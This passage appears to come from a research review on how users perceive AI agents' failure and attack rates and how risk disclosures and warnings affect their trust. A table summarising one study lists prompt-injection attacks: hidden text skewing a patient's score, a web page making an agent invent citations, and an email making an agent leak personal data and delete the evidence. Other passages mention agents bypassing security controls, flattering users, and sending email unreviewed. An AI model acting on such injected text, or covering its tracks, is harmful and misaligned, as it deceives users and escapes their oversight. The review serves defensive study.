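It is easier to predict what users will learn from experience. Suppose an agent fails at 1 task in 1,000, independently and at the same rate for everyone. The chance that a user sees no failure in her first 100 tasks, or ten days of use at ten tasks a day, is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Half of all users will still have seen no failure after about 690 tasks.

If an agent fails on 0.1% of tasks, no user's own record will match that rate after 100 tasks. About 90% of users will have seen no failures. Another 9% will have seen one, which is ten times the true rate, and the rest will have seen more. The average across all users is right, but most users would underestimate the risk if they judged by their own experience, and a few would greatly overestimate it.

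If failures are concentrated among certain users, even more people will see no failures. In the earlier example, one user in ten has invoices that the agent misreads, and 1% of those users' tasks fail. About 94% of all users would then have no failures in their first 100 tasks.

The few users who see an early failure may stay too worried. Hertwig and Wulff describe the "hot-stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids even cold ones. A user who abandons her agent after one bad booking in the first week never sees the hundreds of good bookings that would have followed.

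People who can't avoid a risk are more likely to recover from a bad experience. In a study that Hertwig and Wulff cite, young drivers made fewer hard stops, sharp turns and rapid starts for at least two months after a severe crash. They made more in the third month, but still fewer than before the crash. Employees who have to keep using an agent after it makes a serious mistake might also be careful for a while and then relax.

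Uneventful use can also weaken a warning. Hertwig and Wulff report that people give a warning more weight when they see it before they start making decisions than after safe experiences. An early warning can also have a lasting effect, because the first decision becomes a default. For agents, this suggests showing the rate when the user first grants a permission, rather than in the third month, after hundreds of tasks have gone well.

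However, personal experience doesn't always outweigh the way a risk is presented. In Chaudhry and colleagues' insurance experiments, repeated feedback didn't weaken the effect of stating the risk over a longer period.

### Seeing an AI make mistakes

Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested how people react when they see AI errors for themselves. Both used generative AI and measured how much people relied on it, but neither involved an agent working in someone's accounts.

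In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. If a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price, which gave them a reason to bid honestly.

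People who saw more errors bid less. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who cared only about expected winnings and assumed the tool would keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Between one error and five, the average bid therefore fell by 6 cents instead of 20. That doesn't prove people underreacted, because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability.

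Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the margin of error does not rule out an effect about as large as that of two extra errors. In a survey, easy errors lowered people's expectations of AI's performance slightly more than hard ones did.

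This matters for agents, which can plan a complicated trip and then enter the wrong date in a calendar. The result gives little support to the idea that users will abandon an agent because its mistakes look silly. But participants also saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of reading the rate.

In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, and students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student.

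In the fifth conversation, the model changed the minds of 95% of students if its previous four answers had all been right, 80% if two had been right and 61% if all had been wrong. The 61% is surprisingly high after four wrong answers, but those students had been unsure of their own answers to the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance.

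Students also couldn't tell why the model was wrong. When all its answers had been wrong, they thought it was about equally likely to have made honest mistakes or to have been instructed to mislead them. Users of an agent have a similar problem telling an ordinary error from a prompt injection.

In a study by Jones and colleagues, students learned from the model's record only if they were told the right answers. With this feedback, they followed consistently correct assistants 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without it, they followed correct assistants 38% of the time and wrong ones 48%. The instructions had warned them that the assistant might not always be correct, but the warning didn't help them work out which kind they had.

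Trust also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human ones 65%. Unlike normal assistants, the AI models had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so these figures probably overstate how readily people follow bad advice in everyday use.

Users find out about some agent failures quickly. A user whose agent booked a flight for the wrong day will find out when the confirmation arrives, and a programmer can run the agent's code to see if it works. But a user may never learn that her agent forwarded a private email to a stranger. After months of use, she could have a fair idea of how often her agent makes booking errors but no idea of how often it leaks data, so she depends on a published rate much more for leaks than for booking errors.

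## How users have responded to technology risk disclosures

Suppose an agent's permission screen states that about 1 in 1,000 tasks goes wrong. This helps a user only if she notices the sentence, understands it, forms a roughly accurate belief about the risk, and acts in proportion, for example by checking payments but not newsletters. Studies often measure one of these four outcomes and draw conclusions about the others, which can be misleading because people can obey a warning without understanding it or ignore a rate they understand.

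*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people respond to hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers from an AI. It makes a similar distinction between whether users doubt an answer, check it or rely on it. Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt. A drop in reliance can also be a bad result, because someone who stops following an AI that is right nine times in ten has become more cautious but less well calibrated.

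### A model's stated accuracy

The closest parallel to publishing an agent's failure rate is telling people how accurate an AI model was in a test. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied this in three experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, before consumers had AI agents. Participants read about two people at a speed dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

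In the first experiment, 1,994 Americans each made 40 predictions. Some learned that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of other cases, and others learned nothing about its accuracy. All saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases.

Before that feedback, people who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who were told 60% or 70% or were given no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback, and 1.4% after it. Paying people for correct predictions made no detectable difference.

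All four percentages were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those test scores. They picked cases on which the models agreed, so people received the same advice whichever percentage they saw, but the percentage led some to rely on it more than others did. The experiment recorded how often people followed the model but not how accurate they thought it was, so it can't show whether the high percentages caused too much trust or the low ones too little.

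In the second experiment, 757 people read that a model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, then saw it get 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. The stated accuracy still affected their trust after a perfect record, but it had no detectable effect after the poor one. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between stated accuracies, 50% and 90%, and the stated accuracy then affected trust even after a poor record. The observed record also affected trust, whichever figure people had read.

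People may be wrong to let 20 cases outweigh a large test. A model that gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Whether the large test is better evidence depends on how closely its cases resemble the user's own. People can also misjudge accuracy from experience. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) found that people who corrected an image system's errors by hand thought it less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong, though its accuracy was the same.

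In the speed dating experiments, a poor record could correct an optimistic figure. Users of AI agents seldom get a feedback screen, and when failures are rare, their early experience will usually include none. That experience is more likely to make them give less weight to an accurate figure than to correct an optimistic one.

Publishing a poor figure may not make people careful either. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people used a model's predictions to help them detect deception. They trusted the predictions more when told the model was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than chance when choosing between "deceptive" and "genuine". Trust fell only slightly as the stated accuracy dropped from 87% to 50%. In the speed dating results, by contrast, people who read 60% or 70% behaved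 much like those who read nothing. Still, a developer can't assume that readers will take a bad score as a warning, and some may be reassured that somebody tested the product.

### Probabilities for single answers

An agent could also estimate the chance that a particular booking is wrong. This seems more useful than an average error rate, because the user could check only the doubtful bookings. In experiments, though, people have often believed such estimates without acting on them.

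Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. In one part of the experiment, the models were right on only 55% of the first 20 cases. Some participants saw confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw scores between 0.8 and 1 for the same predictions. Those who saw the higher scores thought the predictions were about 7 percentage points more likely to be correct, but the study found no reliable evidence that they followed the predictions more often. The higher scores also far overstated the models' accuracy on these cases.

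The stated accuracy had the opposite pattern. Raising it from 60% to 90% increased people's belief in the same predictions by 2.7 points, and increased how often they switched to the model's answer by 5.5 points. Both increases were much smaller than the 30-point increase in stated accuracy.

People may ignore probabilities because the probabilities are often wrong. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more accurate ones would help. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. For one group, the researchers adjusted the forecasts to match how often it rained, so that, for example, it rained on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. This cut the average gap between the forecasts and how often it rained from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8. People didn't trust the better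 forecasts more or follow them more closely, and a second experiment about loans had the same result. However, each version had only 30 to 35 participants, and the original forecasts weren't very inaccurate, so there was little room for improvement.

People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Deliberately distorting the displayed probabilities to correct for this made people's decisions follow the model's predictions more closely. For example, if people treat 90% as 80%, the correction displays 90% when the real chance is 80%. But a developer who used this method would knowingly publish false numbers. For a rare failure, the displayed rate would be below the true one, which would be hard to defend to a user who later had a failure.

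Showing people an AI's probabilities didn't clearly improve their decisions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Groups of 20 people answered difficult questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. On logic questions from a law school entrance exam, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and people who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. Either group would have done better by copying the AI every time. The people who saw probabilities accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers (55.0% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (35.0% against 27.5%). They seem to have become more cautious about the AI's answers in general, rather than better at judging which were right, although the groups are too small to be sure.

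On visual puzzles, the group shown probabilities did best, but the differences between the AI-assisted groups could easily be due to chance. That group also rated its display clearer than the groups shown explanations rated theirs. A developer who asked users only whether a display was clear would have learned little about whether it helped them.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that supported the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when they saw a prominent warning and 15.3% when they didn't.

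The title slightly overstates the result. The margin of error is so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also took little notice of the advice to begin with, so a warning had little influence to reduce. And because the cases were ambiguous, following the advice wasn't necessarily a mistake. The trial therefore can't show whether a warning would help people who trust an AI too much.

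In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly false or very false. A warning about possible inaccuracies helped people detect the false answers without significantly lowering their belief in the genuine ones, so it improved their calibration. But the participants' task was to judge accuracy, and a warning may help less when users are focused on something else, such as booking a trip.

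*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) may be a better guide to ordinary use, because its participants were trying to solve problems. The 400 participants answered two logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, and could change their answers. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and others got advice that implied an answer without stating it. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally reduced reliance on good advice too.

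The disclaimer was the only one of the three that helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Participants also tended to gain more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding correctly. With only two questions of each kind, the experiment can't show which tasks a disclaimer suits, but it shows why counting how often people reject an AI's advice is a poor test of a warning.

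*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning about a specific weakness. In the study, 418 British adults judged an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. One group was told beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment, and a check confirmed that the group had understood this. Compared with a group given no examples, this group differed in its trust in individual assessments, but how well its trust matched the AI's performance differed significantly on only three of six measures. The warning had no clear effect on overall trust in the system.

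Participants didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never learned the right answers, like the students without feedback in the study by Jones and colleagues. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read, because the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration. But much of that 31% may come from how they measured calibration, because they used the gap between a person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's set. That gap would have varied from set to set even if everyone had given the same trust ratings. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

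Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail look more promising, and in one set of experiments they cite, these helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

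### Browser security warnings

Browser warnings have a much longer record, much of it based on people's real behaviour. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70.2% of Chrome's.

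These results contradict the common belief that people ignore all security warnings. The gap between the two browsers also suggests that design matters, although their users may differ in other ways. A high rate of obedience doesn't prove that people judge the risk well, because the records don't include whether they were in danger. Many warnings about insecure connections result from a harmless mistake by the website's owner, so some people who clicked through were right to do so.

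Google then redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections. Felt and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, wanted people to understand the warning and obey it. They did not achieve their goal for understanding, but nearly 30% more of all users chose to stay safe, which they credit to a design that made the safe choice visually prominent. They would have called the redesign a failure if they had measured only understanding, and might have thought that users now understood the risk if they had measured only behaviour.

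Whether that counts as a success depends on the purpose. A prominent "back to safety" button is a reasonable default when the danger is serious and users lose little by choosing the safe option. It is less suitable when users are deciding whether to connect an inbox to an agent, because refusing means giving up the benefit, and people may reasonably disagree about what that benefit is worth.

People respond less to a warning after seeing it many times, an effect called habituation. Vance and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, using brain imaging, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment. In the field experiment, people installing phone apps saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested, and obeyed them less and less over time. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance changed.

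Users would probably habituate quickly to an agent that asks for approval before every email. Changing the look of the requests might slow this down, but it wouldn't make them more informative. In the earlier invented example, only 8% of a filter's warnings were correct. A user who learns to click past such a filter has correctly noticed that most of its warnings are wrong, so reducing false alarms is a better remedy than changing how the warnings look.

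### Privacy and security labels

A label lets people compare products before they use them, as a published attack success rate might. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) tested possible labels for internet-connected devices in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* The 1,371 participants generally understood which statements meant more risk, and saw more in a device whose maker sold their data than in one whose maker didn't. But their willingness to buy didn't always match the risk they saw, sometimes because they thought a safer feature would be inconvenient, which can be an informed reason to decline it.

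The survey asked about hypothetical purchases, and people who say they would pay for privacy may not do so when they shop. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai et al., 2011) tested real purchases. Participants used a product search tool that could show a privacy rating beside each shop. When the ratings were easy to see, some people paid extra to buy from shops that protected their privacy better. The tool showed the rating next to the price at the moment of purchase, when a safer shop was one click away, and few real labels have all of these advantages.

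In *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users about Apple's privacy labels for apps. The users found the labels' structure confusing and some of the terms unfamiliar. The labels were also disconnected from the settings that control what an app may do, so a user could read that an app collected her location but not learn from the label how to stop it. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but the missing link to the settings is a fault in the label itself. An agent's system card has the same fault, because readers can't change the agent's permissions from it.

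### Driver-assistance names and descriptions

Some cars can steer and control their speed on certain roads while the driver remains responsible. Like an AI agent, such a system performs most of a task but occasionally needs a person to step in. The system's name is often the first thing a driver learns about what it can do.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, surveyed 2,005 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving only their names. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, whereas Cadillac's "Super Cruise" was designed for hands-free driving on some roads, so the names misled people about which system allowed it. Most participants didn't own these cars, and owners may know better.

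A description can mislead even if everything in it is true. In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) taught 90 people about the same real driving automation system under one of two invented names. The description of "AutonoDrive" emphasised the system's abilities and convenience, while the description of "DriveAssist" emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. People who learned about "AutonoDrive" were more likely to overestimate what the system could do. Because the name and the description changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

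As with agents, long use without incident may not correct such beliefs. Agent developers also name and market their own products. Blanchard and colleagues note that an organisation that posts a disclaimer usually promotes the same system as reliable, which can undo the doubt the disclaimer was meant to create.

### When disclosure adds pressure to comply

Disclosure can make people more likely to follow advice that they trust less. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports this effect in a series of experiments on advisers with a conflict of interest. When people learned that an adviser would gain if they took the advice, they trusted it less. But some felt pressure to take it anyway, because refusing would deny the adviser a benefit that both of them knew about.

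The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. A consumer who sets an agent's permissions alone at her computer decides in private and can usually withdraw them later. The pressure also depends on not wanting to disappoint a person, so it may be weaker with software. It seems more likely to affect a company buyer whose supplier admits over lunch that he earns a commission on the deal. If a study measured only the buyer's trust, this disclosure would appear to have made her more careful.

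### Why some disclosures helped more than others

These cases differ in at least four ways that could explain their results: how specific the disclosure was, whether users saw it when they were choosing, whether a safer option was available, and whether users' later experience supported the disclosure.

| Disclosure | Specific? | At the moment of choice? | Safer option at hand? | Supported by experience? | Result |
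|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy of a model | Yes, a percentage | Yes | Yes, keep one's own answer | Depended on the record shown | Reliance rose or fell with the number, less so after feedback |
| General warning about AI errors | No | Usually | Sometimes, if checking is easy | Users often can't tell | Mixed, from no effect to better detection of errors |
| Browser warning | Yes, about one site or connection | Yes | Yes, go back | Often not, because of false alarms | Many people obeyed, and fewer understood |
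| Privacy rating beside a shop | Yes | Yes | Yes, another shop | Users can't tell | Some people paid for more privacy |
| iPhone app privacy label | Yes, but confusing | Before download | Not linked to the settings | Users can't tell | Misunderstanding |
| Driver-assistance name | No | No | No | Seldom, because failures are rare | Wrong beliefs about what the car could do |

Having a safer option seems to matter most for whether people act. People turned back from dangerous sites and switched shops when doing so took one click. Specific information seems to matter more for what people believe, since a warning about a known weakness gives them a reason to doubt some answers and not others. But no experiment varied all four features, and the cases differ in their dangers, users and what the researchers measured, so the table can't show which feature caused which result. It can suggest what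 to test on agents.

Few disclosures clearly improved calibration. The best examples are the warning that helped people detect false answers without making them doubt genuine ones, the disclaimer on logic questions, and the descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. More often, disclosure made people rely on the technology more or less overall. A higher stated accuracy made people follow the same predictions more, and most of the measures that Bo and colleagues tested made people follow both good and bad advice less. Some disclosures had no detectable effect, including the warning to medical students and the more accurate rain forecasts.

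A developer has to test a disclosure with agents that deserve different amounts of trust to find out whether it improves users' calibration or only makes them more cautious. If people become equally wary of an agent that fails once in 100 tasks and one that fails once in 10,000, the disclosure hasn't helped them judge how much to trust each agent.

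## How people notice and judge the risks of AI agents

No one seems to have published an experiment that shows people an AI agent's failure or attack rate in different formats and measures what they then believe or do. The closest study tested warnings in words on people working with compromised agents, and nearly three quarters of the participants noticed nothing wrong in any of their tasks. Other researchers have asked people how likely, serious or noticeable AI failures are, or studied what people let agents do.

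### Working with a compromised agent

For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online to do office and everyday tasks with an AI agent. Almost nine in ten had a degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and about half used AI every day. The researchers planted a fault in each of nine tasks, and each person did three of them.

| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
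| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert made the agent spell "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose the best job applicant | Hidden text in a résumé inflated the applicant's qualifications |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | Hidden text made the agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed |
| Assess a programmer's code | A comment in the code misled the agent about its quality |
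| Answer a question using the web | A web page made the agent turn off its search tool and invent citations |
| Add a package to a software project | A planted guide led the agent to recommend a malicious package |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | The agent put the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | An email made the agent send out personal information and delete the evidence |
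| Choose a way to travel | A ride service's description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare |

The flight booking is an ordinary failure because it can happen without an attacker. The rest are attacks, mostly prompt injections. In earlier trials with the same model, the planted faults worked 98.9% of the time.

The researchers later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. In the basic test, which showed a disclaimer once at the start, 8.6% of participants perceived a risk, and only 2.7% also described the attack correctly. 24% had noticed the disclaimer.

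Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of tasks. They report a rate of 14.1% across all three warnings they tested, which would be about 43 of the 303 participants, but they also report that 85 participants (28%) perceived an attack. Both figures can be correct only if the 14.1% is a share of the 909 tasks that participants did in total. As with attack success rates, a writer could accurately report either 14% or 28%, depending on whether they count tasks or people.

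Every task contained a fault, so neither figure measures how well people can tell a compromised agent from a sound one. Someone who answered "unsure" every time would have got a perfect score. Some faults also left few visible signs, such as the one in which the agent deleted the evidence.

### Confidence and expertise

Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, and 75.3% felt confident that they could spot problems. But the more confident participants perceived a risk in 8.0% of tasks and the less confident ones in 8.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant explained missing the alerts by saying, "I was more focused on solving problems." People who show awareness of risks in a survey may still overlook them when they are absorbed in a task.

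Technical professionals did no better than other participants at the code tasks. In the basic test, none of the professionals noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of the others, and 9.1% noticed the misleading comment, compared with 13.5% of the others. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of the agent's work but trust its process. But only about 60 people did each code task in the basic test, so these gaps reflect only a handful of people. The results are stronger evidence that expertise didn't help than that it did harm. This still matters to a company buyer who assumes that her engineers would notice a hijacked agent.

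The study also claims that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the fault in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But the published questionnaire describes the attack before asking how serious it is, so the ratings may reflect what participants had just read rather than what they knew while working.

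### Reminders and alerts

Two other groups saw stronger warnings. The first group saw an icon and a short warning beside every response, and perceived a risk in 20.0% of tasks. The second group saw an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious and stayed until they acknowledged it. This group perceived a risk in 25.0% of tasks, and the rate of correctly identifying the attack rose to 17.2%.

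The alert helped most where people could easily check the work. The share of people who perceived a risk rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email and from 7.9% to 15% for travel. The alert group had about 20 people per task, so 15% is three people.

These gains probably overstate the alert's benefit, because it had no harmless tasks to interrupt. Real filters also interrupt harmless work, and users learn to ignore them. The comparison also depends on random assignment, but the paper's methods section reports groups of 101, 103 and 99 members, while its results section reports 183, 60 and 60.

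Participants who saw a reminder or alert but missed the fault often said that they trusted AI more afterwards, and several took the warning as a sign of a carefully designed system. Similarly, users might not take in a published attack success rate but still trust the developer for publishing it.

Of the people who perceived a fault after a reminder or alert, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. That doesn't mean they judged the risk more accurately, because they had just used agents that failed in almost every task, far more often than they should expect in everyday use.

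The study can't show how people would respond to a numerical disclosure, because participants neither saw nor estimated a rate. Participants might have paid more attention to "3 in 1,000" than to a general disclaimer, or they might have missed both. Researchers could test this by adding stated rates like those in the speed dating experiments to this set-up, including tasks with no fault, and asking people how likely they think a hijacking is.

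### Imagining a failure or reading about one

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an invented chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios. In one, the user asks for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. About half read only the opening of their scenario, described something that could go wrong, and said how likely it was. The others also read about a failure, such as a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts, and said how likely this or something similar was to happen in the real world.

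Answers to that question are hard to compare with a failure rate because it has no denominator, such as per user or per day. Many of the scenarios came from real incidents, so something similar had already happened to somebody, but the chance that it will happen to a particular user on a particular day may be tiny. Two participants could therefore answer "very likely" and "very unlikely" and both be right. The two halves of the sample also judged different events, since the first group rated failures they had thought of themselves.

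The survey is more useful for showing which failures people think of. Participants were widely aware of errors they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but they rarely mentioned problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect and use data. The survey cites Tolsdorf and colleagues, who found that people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation, which are also fairly visible.

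If the same is true of agents, people will think of a wrong booking more readily than of a hidden instruction in an email. This is only a guess, because Waso took no actions for its users. The participants also knew more about generative AI than most Americans, and 93% of them used it.

### Failures that users have met

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) found 4,367 Reddit posts that described agents departing from what users expected, and sorted the failures into 23 types, from flattery to bypassing security controls. They then surveyed 73 frequent agent users, who each read descriptions of five types and said whether they had experienced them.

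People were poor at recalling failures without help. When the researchers first asked for an example from personal experience, only 36 of the 73 participants gave a specific one that fitted the definition. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After participants read descriptions of the types, at least one person recognised each type. Of the 16 who read about flattery and excessive apology, 13 had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it earlier.

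The number of people who had experienced a type of failure was almost unrelated to how often people recalled it or how often it appeared on Reddit. A user who judges an agent by the failures she remembers, or by complaints online, may therefore get a distorted picture even of her own experience.

Participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the 23 types. They were guessing how noticeable each failure would be, and the study didn't test whether they could spot one. They rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information significantly more serious than the other types. Five of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls had experienced this failure, and one of the 14 asked about exposed private information had experienced that. Leaks may be that rare, but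 people can report only the ones they discover.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who only considered it plausible. They also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice and were 0.87 points more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues compare this with the gap between risks people read about and risks they experience. The difference may also arise because the study sampled frequent users. Anyone who gave up on agents after a disastrous failure would be missing from that sample, so the study may have mostly reached people whose failures were bearable.

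People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often suggested changing its instructions or checking its work. Changing the instructions was the most common remedy overall, at 36%. This remedy is fragile because an agent can lose its instructions, as OpenClaw did with Summer Yue's instruction to ask before acting.

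### What people hand over

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that people keep destructive tasks for themselves. In the study, 73 students each did 16 tasks on a website management system. Fifty of them had an AI assistant, and half of those were told to use it as much as possible. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting records, 0.39 when reading them, 0.35 when creating them and 0.25 when updating them. These differences were not statistically significant.

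Dizon and colleagues call this result inconclusive, because a count of messages doesn't distinguish careful requests from careless ones. The students also had little to lose, since the researchers had built the system for the experiment. The clearer finding is that differences between students explained about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. A published failure rate would therefore reach both people who delegate almost everything and people who delegate very little, and an average change in use could hide that some rely on the agent too much and others too little.

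Students in one study were much more concerned about an action they couldn't undo, emailing a professor, than about other tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five tasks and rated it from 1 to 5. Their average rating for wanting the agent to ask before acting was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks, which included finding a file and comparing internships. Trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for the others.

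Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people worry more about actions that are irreversible and visible to others than about high stakes alone. They cite students' fairly relaxed attitude to the task with the highest stakes, identifying the right version of an assignment to submit. But in that task the agent only named a file, which students could check before submitting. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so a poorer result may partly explain why students trusted the agent less there.

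All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret". A benchmark that checks only whether the professor received a suitable email would miss it, so a published failure rate could leave out the failure that users mind most.

### How practitioners answer permission requests

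Coding agents ask software practitioners for permission to run commands or change files many times a day. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

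Most respondents said that how carefully they checked a request depended on what it was. For example, 76.6% looked more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. If the agent asked to delete something, 69.2% were less likely to agree, and a further 23.4% said they would never allow it. Many also ruled out access to sensitive data (61.7%) or to email and other personal information (58.9%).

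These rules seem better suited to ordinary errors than to attacks. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions, and an agent that can only read can't delete anything by mistake. But agents encounter prompt injections by reading, and an attacker may be able to steal data without the agent asking to write or delete a file.

People may also act differently from how they say they act. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That could be reasonable if at least 93% of the requests are harmless, so how people handle harmful requests is a better test. Salerno and colleagues also describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

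Yan also let some participants write rules in advance, which might have spared them hurried decisions. These rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or having an AI model review them. For most rules, participants chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was already working.

### Learning a rate from use

Users who don't notice hijackings can't learn from experience how often they happen. Suppose attackers hijack a user's agent in 1 in 1,000 tasks, and she notices 8.6% of the hijackings, the rate in the basic test in *Are You Sure?*. If she runs 2,500 tasks a year, she can expect 2.5 hijackings a year but will notice only about one every five years. If the hijackings are independent, about 81% of users like her will notice none in a year, although only 8% will have had no hijackings.

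If the hijacking rate doubled, 65% of users would still notice nothing in a year. Most people would therefore have no reason from their own experience to prefer the safer agent.

False suspicions would make her experience even less informative. If she wrongly suspected an attack in 1% of her ordinary tasks, she would have about 25 false suspicions a year, or more than 100 for every real hijacking she noticed. The true rate of false suspicions is unknown because *Are You Sure?* included no fault-free tasks. The 8.6% is only a rough guide to everyday use. Nobody normally asks a user whether something looked odd, so she may notice less, but she may also discover an attack weeks later when money is missing from her account.

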